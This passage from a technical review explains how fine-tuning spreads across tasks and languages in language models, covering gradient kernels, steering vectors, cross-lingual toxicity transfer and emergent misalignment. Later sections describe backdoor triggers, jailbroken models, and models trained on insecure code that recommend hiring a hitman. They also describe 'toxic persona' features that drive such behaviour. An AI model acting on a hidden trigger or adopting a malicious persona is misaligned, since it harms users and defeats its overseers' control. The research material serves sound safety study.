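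These neurons help to reconcile the two accounts of arithmetic. Individually, many look like heuristics. For example, one responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. But the neurons also fall into groups whose responses repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The outputs within each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on a circle, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark had proposed. The heuristics and the trigonometric algorithm may therefore partly describe the same neurons. This has been shown for addition in only one model. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, for which the important neurons were often different.

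The experiment also showed that a model can use the right circuit and still give the wrong answer. Llama often failed on questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" When Feucht and colleagues copied its internal state from these failed questions into ordinary sums, the model output the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but could not convert the result into a month. The same kind of failure could explain some of the wrong answers to Italian problems with a high loading.

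### Why overlap is weak evidence of a shared rule

Two tasks can use the same components without sharing a rule. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five open models with 2 to 4 billion weights. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, picking the right name in a sentence and answering science exam questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components whose attribution scores ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. They built one version from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from single neurons.

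They asked how consistent each circuit was across examples, and how specific it was to its task. They measured specificity as

gap = (accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on it without another task's circuit).

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
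| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to one task. For instance, removing the circuit for exam questions could damage addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

Seventeen components of Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models, belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. One of the three attention heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task was. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and helps to process nearly every input, so two tasks that need the same block may otherwise have little in common.

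Measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. With one attribution method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A raw overlap score therefore means little without a comparison to unrelated tasks under the same method.

De Varda and colleagues measured the overlap between arithmetic in digits and in words by comparing single neurons. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between unrelated tasks at that level, so the overlap in arithmetic is more informative than it looks from these figures alone. But de Varda and colleagues used random neurons as the control in their patching test, and did not check whether the circuit for an unrelated task would also predict success on sums in words.

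A neuron or attention head shared across contexts can respond to different information in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined components that models reuse to pick the right name in a sentence and in its translation. Some signals between these components were the same in both languages, while others were specific to one. Circuits with little overlap can still do the same job. Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits for common and rare words that differed in structure, but each circuit also worked on the other's inputs.

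Swapping activations between contexts is a stronger test, because a shared rule predicts the exact answer. If the same circuit handles August and 8, copying the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a month problem should produce "February", and it did. The arithmetic study copied activations only between two problems in the same format. To show in this way that digits and Italian words share a circuit, researchers would have to copy the activations from "44 + 22 =" into a different Italian problem and see whether the model answers "sessantasei".

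## How fine-tuning in one context changes behaviour in others

Fine-tuning a model on English requests changes weights that it also uses for Slovenian ones. How much its Slovenian answers change, and in which direction, depends on how similarly it uses those weights for requests in both languages.

### One gradient step

Let s(x) be a model's output for input x, such as its score for declining, and let one step of gradient descent train the model on a single input xᵤ. The step changes each weight w by −η ∂L/∂w. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂w is the error at the output, ∂L/∂s(xᵤ), times the output's sensitivity to that weight, ∂s(xᵤ)/∂w. The output for another input xₒ therefore changes by about

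Δs(xₒ) ≈ −η K(xₒ, xᵤ) ∂L/∂s(xᵤ), with K(xₒ, xᵤ) = Σ_w ∂s(xₒ)/∂w × ∂s(xᵤ)/∂w.

K measures how similar the gradients of the two outputs are. It is large if the same changes to the weights raise both outputs, zero if the outputs depend on different weights, and negative if raising one output lowers the other.

In the toy refusal model, s = ah + be + c(h × e), the gradient of the score with respect to the three weights is (h, e, h × e). Suppose all weights start at zero, the loss is ½(s − target)², and the learning rate η is 0.1. The first training step uses a harmful English request with a target of 1, so the error, s − target, is −1.

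| Input | Gradient | K with the training input | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | +0.3 |
| Harmful, Slovenian | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | +0.1 |
| Harmless, English | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | +0.1 |
| Harmless, Slovenian | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Training on the English example raises the score of a harmful Slovenian request by a third as much as it raises the example's own score. It also makes the model slightly more likely to decline harmless English requests. A second step, on a harmless English request with a target of 0, lowers that request's score to 0.09, which begins to correct this mistake. The harmful Slovenian request's score stays at 0.1, because K between it and the harmless English request is zero. Many such steps on both kinds of English request bring the harmful Slovenian request's score to ½, the value that training reached in the earlier analysis of this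 model.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the corresponding formula for models that output probabilities:

Δ log p(xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ, yᵤ).

G is the list of probabilities that the model gives the possible outputs for xᵤ, minus the target list, which has a 1 for the correct output yᵤ and 0 elsewhere. K is now a matrix that compares the gradients of the logits. A subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, because probabilities must add up to 1. The formula leaves out terms that grow with η², so it is accurate only for small steps.

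Suppose a model is being trained to decline an English request and currently declines it with probability 0.2. For the outputs "decline" and "comply", G is (−0.8, 0.8). If ηK is 0.1 times the identity matrix for some Slovenian request, the training step changes the logits for that request by +0.08 and −0.08. A 30% chance of declining the Slovenian request rises to about 33.5%. If K were one-tenth as large, it would rise only to about 30.3%. As the model learns the English example, G shrinks towards zero, so each further step has less effect on the Slovenian request.

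Ren illustrates the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training the network on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9, but hardly affected its predictions for a picture of a 0. The size of K changed considerably during training, but after about 30 passes through the data, the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable. Near the end of training, the network no longer confused similar digits in this way, so this kind of spread can be temporary.

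The same effect could produce some kinds of false answer in language models. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) hypothesise that training a model to give a certain reply to one question can make it more likely to use the same phrases or facts in its reply to another.

Preference training also lowers the probability of unwanted replies, which can make other replies less likely too. Suppose a model gives four possible replies the probabilities 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a training step pushes down the last one. The step raises the logit of each other reply by that reply's probability times the learning rate η, so the most likely reply gains the most. With η = 1, the probabilities become about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The two middle replies become less likely even though the training example did not involve them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect,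 and use it to explain why running Direct Preference Optimization for too long can make even the preferred replies less likely.

The formula shows that transfer depends on K, but does not explain why K should be large for an English request and its translation. One possible reason is that a pretrained model already has a representation that it uses to answer both.

### Out-of-context reasoning with a single vector

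In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses information from its fine-tuning data to answer questions of a different kind. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied this in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights, mainly on these tasks:

- **Risky choices.** The model learns always to pick the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios that never label the options. The test asks it whether it is risky or cautious.
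- **Cities.** The model learns the distances and directions between "City 12345" and various real cities. The test asks it which city this is and for other facts about it.
- **Functions.** The model learns to predict the outputs of a Python function that has a random six-letter name. The test asks it to describe the function in words and in code.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights W of a layer alone and trains a small addition to them. The layer's output for an input x changes from Wx to

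Wx + (α/r) BAx,

where A turns x into a list of r numbers, B turns that list into an output vector, and α is a fixed scaling factor. With r = 64, as here, the added vector could point in many different directions, depending on the input.

Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on a single layer and found that the vectors it added at different tokens pointed almost entirely along one line. They collected these vectors at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, which had nothing to do with the training data. They then compared every pair of vectors by cosine similarity, and the absolute value was nearly always close to 1.

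Because of the absolute value, a vector and its exact opposite also score 1. A stronger test is to replace the LoRA addition with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. Wang and colleagues extracted such a vector from the LoRA additions and scaled it to their average size. On the function task it matched LoRA in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well overall. They then trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA, and these did as well as LoRA or better on the three tasks above.

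Training fewer weights sometimes improved generalisation. Models trained with LoRA on all layers learned to make risky or safe choices and to describe them, but hardly generalised on the city and function tasks. Training with LoRA on one well-chosen layer worked much better on functions and somewhat better on cities. Wang and colleagues think that training only one layer probably avoided overfitting. A model that can change in many layers can presumably store more of its training answers separately, while a single vector has to work for all of them.

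One proposed explanation is that the model already represents the concept that training calls for, such as caution, and that circuits for many purposes use this representation. Training on choices would produce a vector that activates it. This would also change how the model describes its own character, because the circuits that produce those descriptions use the same representation.

This fits the one-step formula. If training changes only a vector v that the model adds to its residual stream at some layer, then

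K(xₒ, xᵤ) = J(xₒ) J(xᵤ)ᵀ,

where J(x) contains the sensitivities of the logits to v. Everything before that layer drops out of the calculation. A scenario and a question about the model's character can have nothing in common on the surface and still have a large K, provided that the later layers respond to the same directions in both cases.

There is some direct evidence that the vectors for the risk task represent a concept. Wang and colleagues passed them through the model's output weights to see which tokens they favoured. For the model trained to be safe, the highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, as well as the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions gave no recognisable words.

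### Where the single-vector account falls short

The vectors that training found were very different from the one expected under the simplest version of this account, in which the model's existing vector for, say, London is simply attached to "City 12345". Wang and colleagues computed the expected vector by subtracting the average activation at the codename from the average activation at the real name, and adding it worked well in early layers. The trained vectors also differed considerably between runs with different random seeds.

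Several vectors could have the same effect if later layers use only some directions. For example, if a circuit depends only on the first of two numbers, (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same effect on it, even though their cosine similarity is −0.8. The vectors could therefore still activate a common representation, but nobody could identify it from the trained vector alone.

The vectors were not constant in every sense either. For cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added them only at the codename's tokens. The experimenters had therefore already set the condition "when this city is mentioned", so the vector only had to encode which city it was.

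A fourth task tested a backdoor, a trigger in the prompt that switches a behaviour on. The model learned to choose riskily when the trigger was present and safely otherwise, and was then tested on whether it could report having a backdoor. With either LoRA or a steering vector, the model got almost every new choice right but did worse on the test than the original model. An earlier study of the same task got better results. Because LoRA failed as well, the result does not show that out-of-context reasoning about backdoors needs more than a steering vector.

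Wang and colleagues showed that a fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. They added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was present. They suggest that the vector changes the query at that token so that attention heads attend to the trigger when it is present and copy information from it that happens to favour risk. When they restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working, as this explanation predicts. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

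### A shift that appears on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found similar shifts in a much larger set of models. They examined 33 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Other researchers or members of the team had trained these to believe false facts, hide a word in a guessing game, love cats or, in six cases, give harmful advice. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

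δ = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original).

Adding a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text like its fine-tuning data. For example, one model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe. An AI agent given these results and allowed to ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

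To find out what the shift does, the team removed it from models trained on false facts. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the original one:

new activation = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

When Minder and colleagues removed the shift, all three models they tested predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of them, from the Qwen and Llama families, predicted ordinary web text better. The shift had improved predictions of the training data but worsened them elsewhere, so Minder and colleagues regard it as a form of overfitting. In the third model, from the Gemma family, removing the shift slightly worsened predictions of web text, but so did removing other directions.

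The likely cause is that all the fine-tuning texts had the same subject. Gradient descent adds up the changes that reduce the loss on each example. Changes that differ between examples partly cancel, while a change that helps on every example accumulates. If every document is about baking, making text about baking more likely in every context lowers the loss, and the data has no examples on other subjects to penalise this.

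Mixing in other text provides that penalty. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact greatly weakened the shift, and adding 80,000 brought one of its two measures close to normal. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well, even with the smaller addition. General training for conversation, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable shift.

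These results support Wang and colleagues' account but also limit its scope. A constant vector describes well what a model learns from uniform data, which most experiments on surprising generalisation use, but it may not fit the varied training that developers give to models they release.

### English training in seventeen languages

Li and colleagues studied a close parallel to the spread of refusals from English to other languages, and also examined its mechanism. They trained six models on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one of each pair toxic and the other not. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows the average chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic.

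| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion weights | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Size is probably not why the larger models improved less. Li and colleagues trained all the weights of the two smallest models but used a form of LoRA for the others, which changed less than 2% as many weights. The training also made the continuations somewhat less fluent in every model.

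To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons that produce toxic text in mGPT. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic English comments from the model's activations, then selected the 100 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the direction the classifier used. Of these, 36 were active after English prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The whole model has 196,608 neurons.

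Many of the 36 neurons were multilingual in both their inputs and their outputs. Toxic prompts in various languages activated them, and some promoted words for the same subject, such as sex or corruption, in several languages. Manually lowering the neurons' activity in the model before preference training reduced average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Preference training on English also made the neurons less active in all the languages.

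The one-step formula shows why this would work better in some languages than in others. Suppose training on an English prompt weakens a neuron by changing kⱼ, the pattern that activates it. The gradient for kⱼ is a multiple of the stream vector x_E that the English prompt produces, so the step subtracts some multiple g of it. For a Hindi prompt with stream vector x_H, the match kⱼ · x_H then falls by

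g (x_E · x_H).

If a Spanish prompt had a similarity of 0.9 to its English counterpart and a Hindi prompt only 0.3, the effect on Spanish would be three times as large, other things being equal.

Li and colleagues measured this similarity with a retrieval test, checking whether mGPT's internal vector for each of 200 toxic prompts in another language was closest to the vector for its English translation. Toxicity tended to fall by a larger percentage in languages with better retrieval (r = 0.73). Spanish, French, German and other close relatives of English did best, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had relatively little text in mGPT's training data, did worst.

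This is among the most complete explanations of transfer in a pretrained language model, since it covers the neurons, their effect and the differences between languages. However, an English classifier cannot find neurons that produce toxic text only in Hindi. Li and colleagues also did not reactivate the 36 neurons after training to see whether the toxicity returned, so other changes may have contributed. The result may not extend to every safety task. They cite several earlier studies in which refusals trained mostly in English carried over poorly to other languages.

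### Fine-tuning mostly reuses what is there

This kind of training mainly stops the model from using the vectors vⱼ that promote toxic words, but the vectors stay in the model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, found the same pattern in small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some by translating a program directly into weights and trained others on artificial grammars.

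Jain and colleagues took a model that could count how often one letter, say *a*, occurs in a string, and fine-tuned it to count another letter, *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*s always exceeded the number of *a*s by a fixed amount, say 2. A model can answer correctly on this data by counting the *a*s and adding 2. This method gives the right answer, 5, for a string with three *a*s and five *b*s, but it also gives 5 for a string with three *a*s and one *b*, where the right answer is 1.

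Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. They found that fine-tuning usually produced wrappers and rarely changed the ability underneath. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour. A little further training on the original task often did too, even when the model had seemed to lose the ability completely. They saw similar effects in language models trained on simple children's stories. In the same year, Prakash and colleagues also found that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits, as Minder and colleagues note.

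Wrappers can explain both wide and narrow transfer. If the new task needs the existing ability, the fine-tuned model handles new inputs correctly because the old circuit already did. If the ability only happens to give the right answers on the fine-tuning data, as in the counting example, the model fails on inputs where that coincidence doesn't hold. Wrappers also make trained behaviour fragile. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they fine-tune a model for something else.

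The evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, and from fine-tuning with low learning rates, which tends to keep a model close to its original weights. Long training on a large amount of new data could well build new circuits.

### Training on mathematics alone

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers it generates itself. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. They trained two base models with each method on the same mathematical problems, then tested them on general questions as well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the five general tests.

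| Model and training | Common sense | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| supervised | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| supervised | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| reinforcement learning | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the smaller model's score on a common-sense test by 30 points. The model had started at the level of guessing on the test's five-option questions, so much of the gain may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning. The larger model could already do the test and gained nothing on it. For that model, the main advantage of reinforcement learning was that it did not damage existing abilities.

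Shi and colleagues examined the models with a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of several models using one shared set of features. Supervised fine-tuning quickly produced many features specific to the trained model and displaced some of the original ones. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer new features and mostly adjusted those the base model already had. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal, since supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every word of a worked solution, while a reward for the final answer leaves the model free to reach it in its own way.

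They then searched for the features behind the gains outside mathematics. For each general test, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. They gave each feature k the score

Scoreₖ = average of (fₖ in the trained model − fₖ in the base model),

where fₖ is the feature's activity at the last token of the question. They kept the features that scored at least 20% of the highest score on a test, and then only those that passed on all five tests. This left 50 features in the 4-billion-weight model and 16 in the other.

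Setting these features to zero in the trained models made them fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the model and test. Setting the features to a fixed high value in the base models made them answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. The interventions also moved performance in the expected directions on two other tests that were not used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge, and that the training strengthened a small set of general features that use it.

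The main figures are hard to interpret because the test used only questions that the trained model had answered correctly and the base model had answered wrongly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. If a disturbance makes the base model switch at random to one of the other three options in a four-option question, it will be right a third of the time, and several of the gains are no larger than that. The main results include no comparison with an equal number of random features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to these sets of 50 and 16 features. The finding that the same features changed across all five tests is more secure, though some of those features may have more to do with answering multiple-choice questions than with reasoning.

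### The reversal curse and learning from the prompt

A model can fail to apply what it learned in fine-tuning even to a question that closely resembles a training statement. A model fine-tuned on many sentences of the form "Marta Olin composed *Night Harbour*" can often say what Marta Olin composed but not who composed *Night Harbour*. Researchers call this the reversal curse. When the statement is in the prompt instead, models can usually answer both questions.

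A simple memory shows how this can happen. Let a and b be vectors of length 1 that represent the composer and the work, and suppose that training stores the fact by adding the matrix baᵀ to a layer's weights. The input a then gives

(baᵀ)a = b(a · a) = b,

so the layer recalls the work from the composer. The input b gives b(a · b), which is close to zero if the two vectors are nearly at right angles. Going from the work to the composer would take a different matrix, abᵀ, and training on the forward direction supplies no gradient for it. In the one-step formula, K between the two questions is close to zero, even though a person would regard them as the same fact.

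The steering-vector account of the city task leads to the same expectation. The vector that stands for Tokyo is present only where the text mentions "City 12345", so a question such as "What is the codename for Tokyo?" would not receive it. The successes of out-of-context reasoning are therefore compatible with the reversal curse, because information can spread to very different questions as long as they contain the cue that training attached it to.

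Whether models generalise rules better from examples in a prompt than from fine-tuning is less clear than this might suggest. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies had reached different conclusions, partly because some gave one method more examples or stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the data. They compared the methods on artificial languages, in which a grammar determines exactly which strings of symbols are allowed. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, the same strings either as fine-tuning data or in a prompt, without instructions.

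The test measured whether a model assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to strings made ungrammatical by a single edit. A score of 0.5 means the model did not distinguish them, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. Every model fine-tuned on 512 examples scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt instead, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. A few models learned almost as well from the prompt as from fine-tuning, but most did clearly worse.

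Learning from the prompt also depended more on the symbols than fine-tuning did. When Ghosh and colleagues wrote one of the languages in tokens that had hardly occurred in pretraining, models learned it much less well from the prompt but could still learn it through fine-tuning. Such tokens also made copying harder in the experiments with unseen names. Fine-tuning can adjust the vectors of these tokens, while learning from a prompt leaves them unchanged.

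Ghosh and colleagues tested generalisation outside the training distribution by changing between one and five rules of the grammar. Both methods performed about equally, and did well only on the language with one changed rule. On one dataset of ordinary English, however, fine-tuning generalised better.

The test with changed grammars provides little evidence about transfer between contexts, because it changes the rule itself. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would have no information about the new rules. Keeping the grammar and changing the symbols would be closer to a change of language or format. Ghosh and colleagues used several sets of symbols but gave the models new examples for each, so their results do not show whether a grammar learned in digits carries over to letters.

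## Emergent misalignment: narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour far outside that task. In the best-studied case, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about a husband, for instance, it suggested hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model.

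The main test was eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar score filtered out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Even LoRA with r = 1 was enough to produce the effect, although it can only add multiples of one fixed vector to a layer's output.

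These percentages are hard to compare between studies. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and the usual test does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with several others:

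- **Secure code.** Models trained on similar requests with secure answers did not become misaligned. Fine-tuning on code therefore does not by itself wear away a model's earlier safety training.
- **Jailbroken models.** These had learned to comply with harmful requests, but they did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so a loss of refusals cannot explain their behaviour.
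- **A stated purpose.** Other models learned from the same insecure code, but here the users asked for it, for example to teach a class. They passed the standard test, so the code alone does not determine how far the lesson spreads. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent the answers seem to express matters more.
- **A trigger.** Fine-tuning can also produce a model that is misaligned only when a particular word appears in the request. This rules out general damage, because the same weights give normal answers without the word.
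- **Base models.** A pretrained Qwen model with no training as an assistant also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on safety training.

The last comparison was difficult because the base model responded to everything with code, so Betley and colleagues placed their questions inside a program for a web application. One answer was a script that would display "join my cult", which counts as both insecure code and misalignment, so the rates for base models are rough.

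The control with a stated purpose is also weaker evidence than it first seemed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1 and added cues from the training data to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was educational. The model then gave misaligned answers. The stated purpose had limited the misaligned behaviour to certain contexts but had not prevented the model from learning it.

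The format of a question also affected misalignment in other experiments. Betley and colleagues trained models on 14,927 number sequences generated by a copy of GPT-4o instructed to be evil. They left those instructions out of the training data, though the sequences often contained numbers such as 666. These models were most misaligned when a question had the same layout as the training examples. Asking for answers as Python strings raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure-code model, including some that had passed the ordinary test.

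Stopping training early would probably not help. In a Qwen model, the versions trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps, while the insecure-code version was still getting better at its task. The tendency towards misalignment levelled off after one pass through the data, and removing weight decay made little difference, so the competition between circuits that Varma and colleagues proposed for grokking is an unlikely explanation.

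### Persona features

One explanation is that the flawed code strengthens an internal representation of a malicious character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a representation at OpenAI, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

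h ≈ b + Σₖ fₖ(h) dₖ, with most of the fₖ(h) equal to zero.

Here b is a constant vector, dₖ is the direction of feature k, and fₖ(h) is its strength. The dictionary came from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text and contained 2.1 million features.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then searched for the relevant features in three steps:

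1. They measured how much each feature's average strength on 44 test questions had increased, and kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They added each candidate's direction to the original model to see whether it became misaligned, and subtracted it from the misaligned models to see whether they recovered.
3. They read the texts that activated the most effective features.

Of the ten remaining features, the most effective was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Many of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

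A model that predicts web text has to predict what many kinds of character would write. If strengthening a feature that represents a villain makes every flawed answer in the fine-tuning data more likely, gradient descent will strengthen it, and the model will show the villain's other habits too. In the one-step formula, K is large between insecure code and advice about husbands because both outputs depend on this feature.

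Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers in a single subject, and it became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes included references to having a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number and doesn't describe a villain, so here too the model probably already had a representation of one that training could strengthen.

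In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

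Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features of the ordinary assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) identifies one that is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Zhao and colleagues had found that habits that spread broadly depended on the same part of the prompt. Restoring the feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models. Weakening such features in the original model caused little misalignment, so they seem to protect against misalignment, while the persona features produce it.

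Emergent misalignment is more complicated than the model becoming a villain. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did. Each fine-tuning dataset produced its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment with little training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate in the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This would be expected if fine-tuning mainly changes the strength of a few features. However, in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned and realigned models repeatedly, and most of the apparent speed of realignment disappeared once they controlled for response length. Wang and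 colleagues' result needs the same control before it can be strong evidence.

### One direction or several

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models fine-tuned on different harmful data change in similar ways, as we would expect if all cases of emergent misalignment had a common cause. They computed a misalignment direction for a model by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

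In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more varied data. Some of it expressed odd artistic tastes, and some presented the same content as code instead of conversation.

| Open model | Training data of the two versions | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
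| Qwen | medical advice, artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice, artistic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Vectors that point in different directions can still have the same effect, as in the experiments on out-of-context reasoning, so Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing them. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. The common direction therefore seems to be specific to models trained on conversational data.

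A shared direction could still come from different components in each model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original towards the version's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of five heads in each fine-tuned model with those from the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

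| Training data | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The outputs of the three shared heads in one version could also partly replace those in another. This is better evidence than overlap alone, because Li and Subramani found overlap even between unrelated tasks. But the test used only nine questions, and all three datasets contained conversational advice, the kind of data for which the directions also agree. A model trained on insecure code might rely on other heads.

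### How far the effect reaches

Misalignment after fine-tuning is broad but uneven, and its reach is partly predictable. Li and colleagues ran the original model, before any harmful training, on the fine-tuning examples and averaged its activations to get a centre, μ. They defined the distance of a test prompt x from the training data as

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where h(x) is the original model's activation for the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers to 822 prompts from real users. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the models without harmful training it was only −0.07.

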